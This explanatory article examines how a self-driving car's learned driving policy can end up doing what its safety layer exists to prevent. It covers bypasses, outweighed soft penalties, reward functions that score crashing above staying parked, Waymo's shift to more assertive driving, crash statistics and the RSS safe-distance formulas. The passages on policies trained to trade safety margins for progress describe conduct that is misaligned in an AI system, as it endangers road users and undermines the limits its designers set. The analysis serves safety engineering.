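# Whether an autonomous vehicle's safety controls can be overridden by its own learned driving behaviour

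## What would it mean for a car's driving behaviour to override its safety controls?

Software controls a self-driving car's steering, acceleration and braking, and a growing part of that software is produced by training instead of hand-written rules. The central component is often a learned policy, a trained model that proposes how the car should move next, either as a trajectory (a path with a speed at each point along it) or directly as steering, braking and acceleration commands. Developers train these models on recordings of human driving, by trial and error in simulation, or with both. They also set limits on what the car may do, and build components to enforce those limits. The driving behaviour overrides the safety controls if the policy gets the car to do something that the limits exist to prevent. This can happen in several different ways, most of which don't involve disobedience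 by the policy.

It also matters whether anyone is watching the road. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the usual reference, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed continuously, but a person has to watch for hazards, supervise at all times and take over immediately when necessary. At Level 4, which includes driverless taxis, the system does all the driving within set conditions, such as one city or one type of road, and nobody in the car has to be ready to help. The system's design determines its level, whatever the people in the car do, so someone who stops watching the road at Level 2 is still the driver.

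### One planning cycle

Suppose a car comes up behind a delivery van stopped in its lane while a cyclist approaches from the other direction. The car's software repeats roughly the same sequence of steps many times a second.

A driving decision begins with sensor data. On Waymo's driverless taxis (Level 4), cameras detect signs and the colour of traffic lights, lidar (a laser scanner) measures the shape of the surroundings in three dimensions, and radar tracks how fast things are moving, even in heavy rain or fog, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Perception software turns the data into a description of the scene, such as a stationary van, a moving cyclist and the edges of the lane. Prediction software estimates where each road user will be over the next few seconds. The planner, which contains a learned policy, then proposes a trajectory,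 such as pulling out round the van before the cyclist arrives or waiting behind the van.

In some cars, a safety layer then checks the proposal. This is a component separate from the policy that can change or replace the proposal. Companies also call it a guardrail, checker, validation layer or safety filter. It compares the proposal with a safety envelope, the set of states and actions that the designers treat as safe. A very simple envelope is a minimum distance to the car ahead, while more advanced ones use formulas for reaction time and braking. If pulling out would leave the cyclist too little room, the safety layer can adjust the trajectory, or reject it and order a fallback, such as braking in lane or pulling over. Each such change or replacement is an intervention. The resulting trajectory goes to a controller, which converts it into commands for the actuators, the hardware that turns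 the wheels and applies the brakes. The cycle then repeats with fresh data.

The check can sit at different points in this chain. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) places it at the end, where a guard replaces the driving model's command with the closest safe one only if the original breaks an explicit traffic-safety rule. Waymo's validation layer works earlier, testing whole trajectories against physical limits and traffic laws.

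(SAE uses "fallback" more narrowly, for the response to a system failure or to the car leaving its operating conditions. At Level 2 that response is the driver's job. At Level 4 the system itself must bring the car to what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop. In one of the standard's examples the car turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and summons help.)

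Many cars also have a simpler safeguard that does not depend on any of this. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when a collision is imminent, and it is usually present whether a person or software is driving. US law describes AEB in terms of a human driver. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), issued by the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires the system to warn the driver and then apply the brakes "if the driver fails to do so". SAE International does not count AEB as driving automation, because it intervenes only momentarily and does not change who or what is driving. Manufacturers may combine AEB with automation at any level. From Level 3 upwards, though, SAE's standard treats avoiding crashes as part of the driving system's own job, so a driverless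 car may not have an emergency brake that is independent of its planner.

AEB technology is also unfinished. The US standard adopted in 2024 gave carmakers until September 2029 to fit systems that also brake for pedestrians. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that NHTSA proposed in November 2026 to move the deadline to September 2031. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said this was because the technology "has not progressed as much as expected".

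### Where the learned models sit

In older designs, engineers wrote the rules for perception, localisation and planning by hand. *Autonomous driving stack architecture*, from the open-source driving project Autoware, describes a move away from that design in stages. First, a learned planner replaces the hand-written one, since merging, nudging forward and giving way are easier to learn from human driving than to write as rules. Then perception becomes a learned model too, but it still passes the planner an explicit description of the scene that engineers can inspect. In the next stage, a single network turns sensor data into a trajectory, with no separate detector for traffic lights or lanes. The last stage adds back separate perception modules, which can use lidar and radar, and a "safety guardian" that compares their output with the learned model's predictions. Autoware is near the start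 of this process. Its 2.0.0 release still runs the rule-based planner by default and offers a learned one as an option.

An end-to-end driving system uses one jointly trained network to map sensor data to a trajectory or to commands. Such a system can still include safety checks. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls the term overloaded because many current systems described as end-to-end keep explicit maps, object lists and even safety filters. They count as end-to-end because training couples all their parts around the final driving behaviour.

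Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which a separate onboard layer verifies the trajectory that learned components generate. One component fuses the sensor data, and another, a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle on an otherwise clear road. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. Training adjusts all three components together. Guan and colleagues expect practical systems generally to need a similar arrangement, in which an assurance layer checks that what the neural policy proposes stays inside the safety envelope. They also state that the public evidence for the safety of end-to-end driving is mostly benchmark scores, with few formal guarantees.

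### Hard and soft constraints

A driving system can treat a limit as a soft constraint, weighing a penalty for breaking it against the benefits of the action, or as a hard constraint, which makes any action that would break it unavailable.

Suppose a driving policy gains 1 point for each second it saves and loses 4 points for breaching a safety limit. A manoeuvre that saves 5 seconds but breaches the limit scores 5 − 4 = +1. Staying within the limit scores 0, so the policy breaches it. If the designers raise the penalty to 6, the same manoeuvre scores −1 and the policy stays within the limit. But a manoeuvre that saves 7 seconds scores 7 − 6 = +1, so the policy breaches the limit again. Raising the penalty increases the benefit needed for a breach to score above 0, but a large enough benefit will always exceed it. With a hard constraint, the planner first removes every option that breaches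 the limit and then picks the best of those left, however much time a breach would save.

Real reward values can be as lax as these invented ones. *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) trains a policy with a reward of +10 for reaching the destination and −5 for a collision. On those two terms alone, a policy that crashed on two trips out of three and completed the third would score zero, the same as a car that stayed parked. The further rewards for progress and speed favour driving even more.

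*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined nine published reward functions in enough detail to score whole trips with them. Seven gave a higher score to a drive that ended in a crash halfway than to leaving the car parked. The paper also calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same under each function, a measure of how much risk the function tolerates. For all nine, that rate was at least as high as the paper's rough estimate for drunk 16- or 17-year-old drivers in the US. The functions came from research projects, including one on a racing game, so the result isn't direct evidence about cars on sale. But it shows that a penalty that looks like a safety rule can easily be only a weak preference. Designers keep such penalties low because a policy penalised too heavily for collisions early in training may learn not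 to move.

The risk budget falls between the two forms. It caps the expected total of unsafe events over a trip. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that learn, that a policy can meet such a budget on average and still be unsafe on a particular trip.

Hard constraints have their own drawbacks. A ban on crossing the centre line also stops the car from swerving into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a child. If every available action breaches some limit, the planner has no permitted option, so developers must design a fallback in advance. Hard constraints also depend on accurate information, since software cannot rule out actions that would hit a pedestrian it has not detected.

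### Six ways in which a limit can fail to bind

Gao and colleagues use the term "intervention authority" for the question of who or what may modify, reject or replace an action. In a car with a safety layer, the layer holds that authority over the policy. Taken literally, an override would mean that the policy's command takes effect although the layer has rejected it or never examined it. People use the word much more loosely, for any case in which the car did what a limit should have stopped, and this looser use covers six different things.

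1. A *bypass*: the policy has a path to the actuators that avoids the check. The safety layer might examine every trajectory, for instance, while a second connection carries steering commands straight from the policy to the wheels. Only a bypass is an override in the literal sense. Whether one exists is a question about how the parts connect, and engineers can answer it by tracing the connections.

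2. An *outweighed limit*: the limit was only a cost, and the benefit was larger. The policy has then done exactly what its scoring called for. This can happen inside a safety layer as well as inside a policy. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes one called FusionAssurance, which chooses the final trajectory by weighing obstacle avoidance in a single cost function with comfort, the desired speed and closeness to what the neural network proposed.

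3. A *common-cause failure*: the check is blind to what the policy missed, because one fault defeats both. If the perception software misses a pedestrian and both components work from its output, the policy proposes to drive on and the safety layer finds nothing wrong. Old information has the same effect, and Gao and colleagues give the example of an out-of-date estimate of the robot's state that feeds both the planner and the filter.

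4. A *dead end*: the policy enters a state from which no safe action remains. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (about 67 mph) that can slow by 8 metres per second every second needs some 56 metres to stop. Suppose the envelope forbids only coming within 10 metres of an obstacle. With a stationary lorry 40 metres ahead, the car is inside its envelope, and if it has no room to swerve it will hit the lorry anyway. The safety layer orders full braking, the brakes obey, and the order comes too late.

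5. A *coverage gap*: the limit does not extend to the behaviour in question. A safety layer that tests only for collisions will pass a trajectory that rolls through a stop sign at an empty junction, because there is nothing to collide with. Autoware warns that a policy trained by simple imitation may pick up just this habit from human drivers.

6. A *loosened limit*: people disabled the check or relaxed it. A driver may switch a function off, or a company may offer a more assertive driving profile, a setting that makes the car accept smaller gaps or higher speeds. The check may also never have been running. Autoware's code library includes a validator that rejects trajectories for breaking the vehicle's physical limits, crossing map boundaries or ignoring traffic lights and crosswalks, but release 2.0.0 does not launch it.

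One crash can involve several of these failures. If the speed limit was only a penalty in the planning objective, the car may arrive too fast, and may then have no safe action left. To a bystander, each failure looks the same because the car didn't stop. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to know what the policy proposed, what information the check had, whether it intervened, and which command reached the brakes.

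## Why do human-like driving policies press against safety limits?

How often a safety layer intervenes depends largely on how close to the limits the learned policy normally drives. A policy trained on human driving will drive fairly close to them, because people do. Training that rewards progress makes it drive closer still, and traffic has the same effect, because a car that always gives way can wait a very long time.

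### Imitation copies the margins that people leave

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded driving. For each moment in the recordings, the training software compares the policy's proposal with what the human driver did and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. In plain imitation learning, this comparison doesn't take safety limits into account. If most drivers in the data do 35 in a 30 zone, a policy that keeps to 30 scores worse than one that copies them. The same applies to the rolling stops that Autoware warns about. The recordings also leave out most of the drivers' reasons. Someone who rolls through a stop sign may have checked both directions first, but a policy can learn to roll through without checking.

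Following distance is the easiest of these habits to measure. Under a German rule of thumb, "halber Tacho" (half the speedometer), drivers should keep a gap in metres equal to half their speed in kilometres per hour. At 100 km/h that is 50 metres, or about 1.8 seconds. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses a formal safe distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a published model that calculates minimum gaps from speed, reaction time and braking strength. The paper sets the braking figures so that the safe distance roughly matches the German rule, then searches drone recordings of German motorways for pairs of cars that came closer than this distance.

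*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) measured how common such lapses are by scoring drivers in Waymo's open motion dataset against a safety-distance rule. It used about 14.3 million data points, and a score of 1 meant full compliance. Just over half of the drivers followed the rule strictly. The rest broke it, mostly by a small margin. The overall score was 0.867, and hardly any driver scored below 0.4. Some of the lowest scores came from perception errors, in which the detected outlines of two vehicles overlapped, rather than from real driving.

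These proportions depend on the formula as well as on the drivers. Assuming a longer reaction time lengthens the required gap, so more drivers violate it even if their driving hasn't changed. Still, a policy that faithfully imitates such drivers will regularly propose gaps that a formal limit forbids. If the policy has learned to follow at 1.4 seconds and the safety layer enforces 1.8, the layer will intervene almost whenever there is a car ahead, and a safeguard meant for exceptional moments will be controlling ordinary driving. Developers can either retrain the policy to leave a larger gap or shorten the gap that the safety layer requires.

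### Progress rewards use up the spare margin

Reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error, needs no human examples, but it needs a reward, which almost always includes a term for progress. As the earlier arithmetic showed, that term can outweigh a penalty for unsafe behaviour. It also affects a policy that never deliberately trades safety for time.

A safety layer might allow any gap over 20 metres, while the reward grows with every second saved. A policy that holds 30 metres loses a little reward whenever another car moves into the space, so training will tend to reduce the gap towards 20. If the policy aims for exactly 20 metres and its distance measurements err slightly in both directions, the car will be closer than 20 metres about half the time. Breaches can therefore occur without any intent, because the best-scoring behaviour is at the edge of the limit, where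 small errors are enough to cross it.

The rarity of crashes makes the problem worse. Suppose that nosing out early at a junction saves 2 seconds, worth 1 point each, and causes one additional crash in every 10,000 crossings. The habit gains 20,000 points over those crossings, so caution scores better only if the penalty for a crash is more than 20,000 points. The penalty also has no effect until a crash happens in training, and a run of 5,000 crossings has about a 61% chance of including no such crash. Developers can add explicit safety constraints to the training, but a constraint on crashes also requires a way to estimate risks that rarely show up.

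### A car that always waits may never go

Formal safety distances get very long if they cover every possibility, which is an objection to making the limits generous and enforcing them strictly. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) assumes that the car ahead will brake like an ordinary human-driven car, not a race car. Planning for the extreme case would be safe but would worsen traffic flow and annoy other drivers. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) makes a similar point about road surfaces. The safe gap on an icy hill is far longer than on flat, dry pavement, and people are unlikely to want to use a car that keeps the worst-case gap everywhere.

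Longer following gaps reduce the number of cars a road can carry. At 100 km/h, cars 5 metres long with 50-metre gaps pass a fixed point at a rate of about 1,800 an hour per lane, compared with about 3,050 for one-second gaps of around 28 metres. *Vision Zero* (2019) disputes that safety has to reduce throughput, and argues that a variant of RSS built into human-driven cars could eliminate crashes without doing so. However, its mathematical guarantee holds only if everyone on the road follows the rules, which a robotaxi in today's traffic can't assume.

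Merging is harder than following. A 5-metre car that must keep 50 metres clear in front and 50 behind needs a gap of 105 metres, and there is no such gap if the drivers in the next lane are following one another one second apart. Human drivers merge anyway by signalling and edging over until somebody slows to let them in, so the gap opens only after the merge has begun. During the first part of the manoeuvre, the distances are shorter than the formal limit, and a strict safety layer would abort the merge.

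Roboticists call the extreme version the freezing robot problem. A cautious planner avoids everywhere a person might be, and that area grows the further ahead it predicts. If two pedestrians are standing on opposite kerbs of a street 8 metres wide, and each could walk at 1.5 metres per second, then after 3 seconds each could be up to 4.5 metres from the kerb. Their possible positions now cover the whole width of the road. The planner treats every path between them as unsafe and the car stops, although both people are only waiting for it to pass. To get moving again, the planner has to take into account that people respond to the car and that most will not step out in front of it.

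Even if a car doesn't freeze completely, a little more caution can make it wait much longer. If cars pass a junction at random at an average rate of *q* per second, and the waiting car needs a gap of *T* seconds, its average wait is (e^(*qT*) − *qT* − 1)/*q* seconds. With a car passing every 3 seconds on average, a driver who needs a 4-second gap waits about 4 seconds, one who needs 8 seconds waits about 32, and one who needs 12 waits about two and a half minutes.

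Other drivers also adapt to how they expect a car to behave. If a car is known to yield every time at a four-way stop, people will go ahead of it every time. It gets its turn only if the others believe it will go, and in the long run they'll believe that only if it does. Being assertive here means accelerating into a space that another road user could still take and relying on hard braking if they do, so the safety margin is narrow for at least a second or two.

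### What caution costs

Blocked streets are the most visible effect of excessive caution. In November 2026, a Tesla driver in San Francisco filmed 23 of Waymo's driverless taxis (Level 4) queuing behind a van on Brannan Street. According to Herger (2026), in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, the van had apparently double-parked and the cars would not cross a double solid line to get past. This is one blogger's reading of a video, and Waymo's explanation could be different. Technical failures can also leave robotaxis standing in the road. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) describes stalled Waymos adding to gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations, after which the mayor asked for new statewide standards.

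The best independent evidence gives only partial support to the common argument that timid driving leads other cars to hit from behind. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymos ran into the car ahead 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often than into human-driven cars, but this estimate rested on 13 crashes, and its confidence interval narrowly included no difference. So even in their more cautious years, Waymos were apparently not hit from behind more often than human-driven cars. Being hit from behind was still one of their most common kinds of crash, and their advantage over human drivers was much smaller there than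 in crashes where they hit the car ahead.

Hard braking also hurts the people inside. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) summarises workplace-injury data that the news site TechCrunch obtained. Sudden braking and swerving led to at least 24 reported injuries in 2024 and 2025 among test drivers in vehicles that Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, were developing for driverless use. Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that their modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026, at almost any speed, when the system detected something that wasn't there. One employee said the entire system sometimes shut down, stopping the car abruptly even from high speed. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* attributes 11 of the 2025 injuries to Transdev, the contractor that employs Waymo's test drivers.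 One Transdev driver in Phoenix missed more than 150 days of work after an unexplained braking event.

The 24 injuries can't be converted into a rate without the number of miles driven. The cases also differ in whether the braking was needed. One Waymo test driver needed 175 days off after the car braked hard because it had detected children in its path. If the children were in danger, the safety function worked as intended, even though the driver was hurt. Braking for an object that doesn't exist can cause the same injury with no safety benefit.

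False alarms are hard to remove without weakening the protection. Suppose a car meets a real emergency once every 100,000 miles and has a false alarm every 5,000. Then 20 out of 21 emergency stops are unnecessary, and the passengers will think the system is broken. Engineers can make the software wait a fifth of a second longer to confirm a hazard. That would prevent many false alarms, but at 45 mph the car would travel another 4 metres before braking for a real child. False stops therefore create pressure to make the safety layer less sensitive, as well as pressure to change the policy.

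### How Waymo's cars became "confidently assertive"

Waymo, for example, deliberately made its driverless cars less cautious. For years the cars had a reputation in San Francisco for extreme politeness. In December 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* article *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reported that this had changed.

Residents had noticed this kind of driving for some months. In September, Sophia Yen was driving behind two Waymos in a two-lane tunnel when both changed lanes at once, in a zigzag. Marc Schreiber was on a crosswalk and had just passed in front of a waiting Waymo when it started to accelerate. At a four-way stop in Pacific Heights, a Waymo went at the same time as the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes seconds later without signalling. One woman relayed a friend's account of a Waymo that slowed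 at an intersection but never fully stopped. Waymo said it designs its cars to come to a full stop.

Some customers preferred the new style. Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos since May 2024, used to avoid them for trips downtown. She had once sat in one for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. Now she thought Waymos got around as well as an Uber driver, although they sometimes passed closer to other cars than a person would.

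Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, confirmed that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He called this "really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco", because the city is busy and passive cars become disruptive. He gave the example of a delivery truck stopped in the lane, where drivers aren't supposed to cross a double yellow line but also aren't supposed to obstruct traffic. A human would go round the truck even if that meant crossing the line, and Waymos had now learned to do the same. If Herger's reading of the video is right, 23 Waymos failed to do this a year later. Ludwick wouldn't discuss particular cases of rule-breaking, but said that the cars are designed to respect the rules of the road and that those rules can conflict.

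This is a reasonable defence of crossing the line, but it doesn't account for everything the residents saw or establish what the engineers changed. They may have retrained the learned policy, changed the scores that rank its proposals, or relaxed a rule in the validation layer that checks them. If they changed only the policy, the cars now press harder on the same limits, whereas a change to the validation layer would have moved the limits themselves. Someone watching from the pavement couldn't tell which of these had happened. Tesla's driving profiles, by contrast, give the driver part of that choice as a setting.

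### Human-like, assertive, unlawful and unsafe

Press coverage of the change tended to conflate human-like, assertive, unlawful and unsafe driving. Human-like driving resembles what people do in the same situation. Assertive driving claims space or priority instead of yielding it. Unlawful driving breaks a traffic rule, and unsafe driving makes a crash or an injury more likely.

Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, retold the *Journal*'s story and listed running red lights among the behaviours the newspaper had observed, but Bindley's article does not report this. Wilkins also blamed the new driving style for a Waymo that drove past a red light into a police standoff, and listed another Waymo's hitting a dog as one of the style's drawbacks, without evidence that assertiveness played a part in either incident. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars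 Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) likewise linked the push for human-like driving to the debate over that dog and a well-known neighbourhood cat that a Waymo killed in October 2025. A car can hit an animal because it was driving too assertively, because it failed to detect the animal, or because it could not have stopped in time.

The San Bruno case shows that a driverless car can break the law without clearly being assertive or dangerous. Police there had been talking about how human the cars were becoming when a Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of them, under a sign forbidding it. The car may have misread the sign, and nobody reported any danger. California law at the time gave the officers no way to cite a car without a driver, so they could only speak to a company representative through the car's loudspeaker. Since July 2026, police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice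 of noncompliance, according to *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026).

Parking shows that a car can break the law often with little assertiveness and probably little danger. Maxwell reports that Waymo collected 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and another 4,131 by mid-July 2026, most often for using spaces reserved for vehicles such as tour buses. Braking hard for an obstacle that isn't there may break no rule and isn't assertive, but it has injured people. Passing a stopped school bus, as some Waymos have done, is both unlawful and unsafe, however gently the car does it.

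Each kind of limit therefore misses different behaviour. A minimum-distance rule does not catch an illegal U-turn on an empty street, and a traffic-rule check does not catch legal acceleration close behind a pedestrian.

### What the crash rates show about assertiveness

Since the change, Waymo has continued to publish comparisons between its driverless cars and human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. The first row below comes from an analysis of Waymo's data up to mid-2025 by the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin, which eWeek reported. The other rows come from Waymo's own later releases, the last of which covers driving up to June 2026.

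| Driverless miles covered | Fewer crashes with serious injury or death | Fewer crashes with an airbag deployment | Fewer crashes with any injury | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nearly 100 million | 91% | not given | 80% | eWeek |
| over 170 million | 92% | 83% | 82% | Waymo |
| over 220 million | 94% | 82% | 82% | Waymo |
| 271.3 million | 95% | 82% | 82% | Waymo |

A rough calculation suggests that Waymo's safety did not decline in its later miles. Each row includes all the miles in the rows above it, so good early results could in principle hide a decline. If the human rate of injury crashes is set at 100, Waymo's rate was about 20 over its first 100 million miles and about 18 over all 271 million. The later 171 million miles must therefore have had a rate of roughly 17. If the rate had instead doubled to 40 after mid-2025, the latest figure would show 67% fewer injury crashes, not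 82%. The calculation assumes that the human benchmark was equally demanding in both periods, which is only approximately right because Waymo's mix of cities changed, but a large rise in injuries would still be visible.

Another count supports this. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that were serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time, so it had fewer than 0.8 such crashes per million miles. Many of them involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Raw counts can mislead. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell.

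Someone worried about pushy driving would look first at crashes at intersections and with pedestrians. Up to June 2026, Waymo counted 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404, and 7 with pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93. Its smallest advantage was in rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169, and these made up nearly half of all its injury crashes. If assertiveness mainly meant fewer puzzling stops, it should reduce rear-end crashes, but the published totals don't separate the periods before and after the change.

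The main weakness of the figures for this purpose is that Waymo pools all its software releases, arguing that splitting the miles would leave too few events for reliable statistics. This is plainly true for the most serious crashes, of which there were about 3 where human drivers would have had 58, a 95% reduction. It's less convincing for injury crashes in general, of which there have been around 180. Outsiders could try to compare crash rates before and after the driving style changed, because Waymo publishes the date of each crash and its release notes (Waymo, 2025) link to earlier versions of the mileage data. But they would need to know when the style changed, and regular software updates may have changed it gradually. They would also struggle to separate its effect from that of other improvements, since a more assertive policy could have added some risk while better perception removed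 more.

Independent research can't yet settle the question. Teoh and colleagues found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, but their data end in December 2024, before the residents' observations begin. They also warn that beating the human average doesn't make a system "safe", because that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Zipper (2026) is even more sceptical, and answers the question in the title, *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, with "We Don't Know".

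The comparison also leaves out freeways, because Waymo has driven relatively few miles on them. Maxwell describes a November 2026 video of a Waymo speeding past traffic on Interstate 280 and coming dangerously close to a highway patrol car. The police had not commented on the video. A week later, KTVU published *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo linked that stoppage to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, which may have nothing to do with assertiveness.

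Crashes are also a late sign that safety margins are shrinking. A car can leave half its former margin and still go for months without hitting anything, because other drivers brake or pedestrians step back. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, which don't count as crashes if there is no contact. Records of near misses, hard braking and interventions by the safety layer would reveal the change much earlier. Waymo's public safety data, however, cover miles and crashes.

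## How is a safety envelope defined?

Whether a learned policy breaches its safety envelope depends partly on where the designers set the envelope's limits. The best-known published method for setting them is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), introduced in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They wanted to prove safety from equations because proving it by test driving alone would take too long. By their figures, human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, so showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take roughly 30 billion miles. Changing even one line of the planning software would mean repeating those miles.

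### The safe following distance

Suppose a car brakes suddenly and the car behind it brakes after a short delay. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) defines the safe distance as the smallest gap that prevents a collision, which is the rear car's stopping distance minus the front car's.

The formula uses the speeds of the rear and front cars, v_r and v_f, and four assumptions. The rear car starts to brake after a response time ρ, during which it may accelerate at a rate of up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_min, while the front car never brakes harder than b_max.

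During the response time, the rear car covers v_r·ρ at its original speed. Accelerating adds up to ½·a·ρ² and leaves the car travelling at v_r + ρ·a. A car that brakes from speed v at a constant rate b takes v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers v²/(2b). The rear car therefore needs another (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) to stop, while the front car travels v_f²/(2·b_max) before stopping. Together these give:

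d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

If the result is negative, as it can be when the front car is much faster, the safe distance is zero.

Two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (about 67 mph), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². If b_min is 4 m/s², the rear car covers 15 metres at its original speed and 0.25 metres more by accelerating, then needs 120.1 metres to stop from 31 m/s. The front car stops in 56.3 metres, so the safe distance is about 79 metres. If b_min is 8 m/s², the rear car brakes from 31 m/s in 60.1 metres, and the safe distance falls to about 19 metres.

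A policy that has learned to keep a human-like gap of 30 metres, or one second, constantly breaches the first envelope but easily satisfies the second envelope. A count of how often a policy "violates" RSS therefore means little without the parameters used.

The choice of b_min also determines how hard the car must brake whenever the gap becomes too short. With b_min at 4, the car keeps a long gap and can brake fairly gently. Raising b_min to 8 lets it follow closely, but it then has to brake almost as hard as a car can on dry road.

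Published parameter sets vary widely. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* uses values chosen to match the German half-the-speedometer rule. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses different values to compare RSS with models used in regulation. The table shows the formula's result for each set, with both cars travelling at 30 m/s.

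| Parameters from | ρ (s) | a (m/s²) | b_min (m/s²) | b_max (m/s²) | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above, gentle braking | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 79 m |
| *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* | 0.6 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 53 m |
| Mattas and colleagues | 0.75 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 35 m |
| Example above, hard braking | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 19 m |

Every extra tenth of a second of response time adds about 4 metres to the 19-metre distance. This is a particular concern if some of the driving software runs on computers outside the car. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts the model for that case. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the parameters. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for an open-source RSS library, offers its values only as suggestions.

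In practice, a car also needs to stay further back than the formula requires. If it follows at exactly the safe distance, even light braking by the car in front leaves it too close. Mattas and colleagues therefore gave their simulated RSS car enough extra room to keep a safe distance while the car in front brakes at the assumed maximum rate for one response time. With their parameters, this increases the gap at 30 m/s from 35 metres to about 58.

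The formula's derivation also assumes that the front vehicle can brake harder than the rear one, so that the gap is smallest once both have stopped. Suppose a car at 30 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² is behind a lorry at 20 m/s that can brake at only 4 m/s². If the car takes half a second to respond and does not accelerate in that time, the formula gives a safe distance of 21.3 metres. But the car closes in by 23.5 metres before its speed drops to the lorry's, so it hits the lorry while both are still moving. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* proposes a new following-distance equation to cover edge cases that the original analysis left out.

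### The proper response and the other rules

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the distance is no longer safe, and the cars must then follow a "proper response". During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate faster than *a*. It must then brake at *b_min* or harder until the distance is safe again. If it stops while the distance is still unsafe, it must stay stopped. The front car's only restriction is that it must not brake harder than *b_max*.

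The safety proof starts with a safe gap that shrinks to the limit. By definition, the limit leaves the rear car just enough room to respond and stop, even if the front car brakes at b_max. The proper response therefore ends without a collision, either with a safe gap or with the rear car at a standstill. The same argument applies each time the gap shrinks to the limit, so it covers the whole drive. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, to confirm the result for following and braking.

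RSS sets the minimum sideways distance similarly. It assumes that two neighbouring cars drift towards each other during the response time and then brake sideways, and it requires a small margin to remain between them. With the parameters that Mattas and colleagues used, two cars driving straight ahead need about 1.4 metres between their sides. That gap is realistic on a motorway, but 2-metre-wide cars centred in adjacent 3-metre city lanes are only 1 metre apart, so city driving needs different parameter values.

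A situation counts as dangerous only if both the lengthwise and the sideways distance are unsafe. If one unsafe distance were enough, any two cars driving side by side would count as being in danger. The required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If a car drifts towards its neighbour, both must stop moving sideways towards each other, whereas if a car closes in on the one ahead, it must brake.

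The full model formalises five rules:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give, not something to take. A car with a green light must still brake for one stuck in the junction.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash whenever that is possible without causing another.

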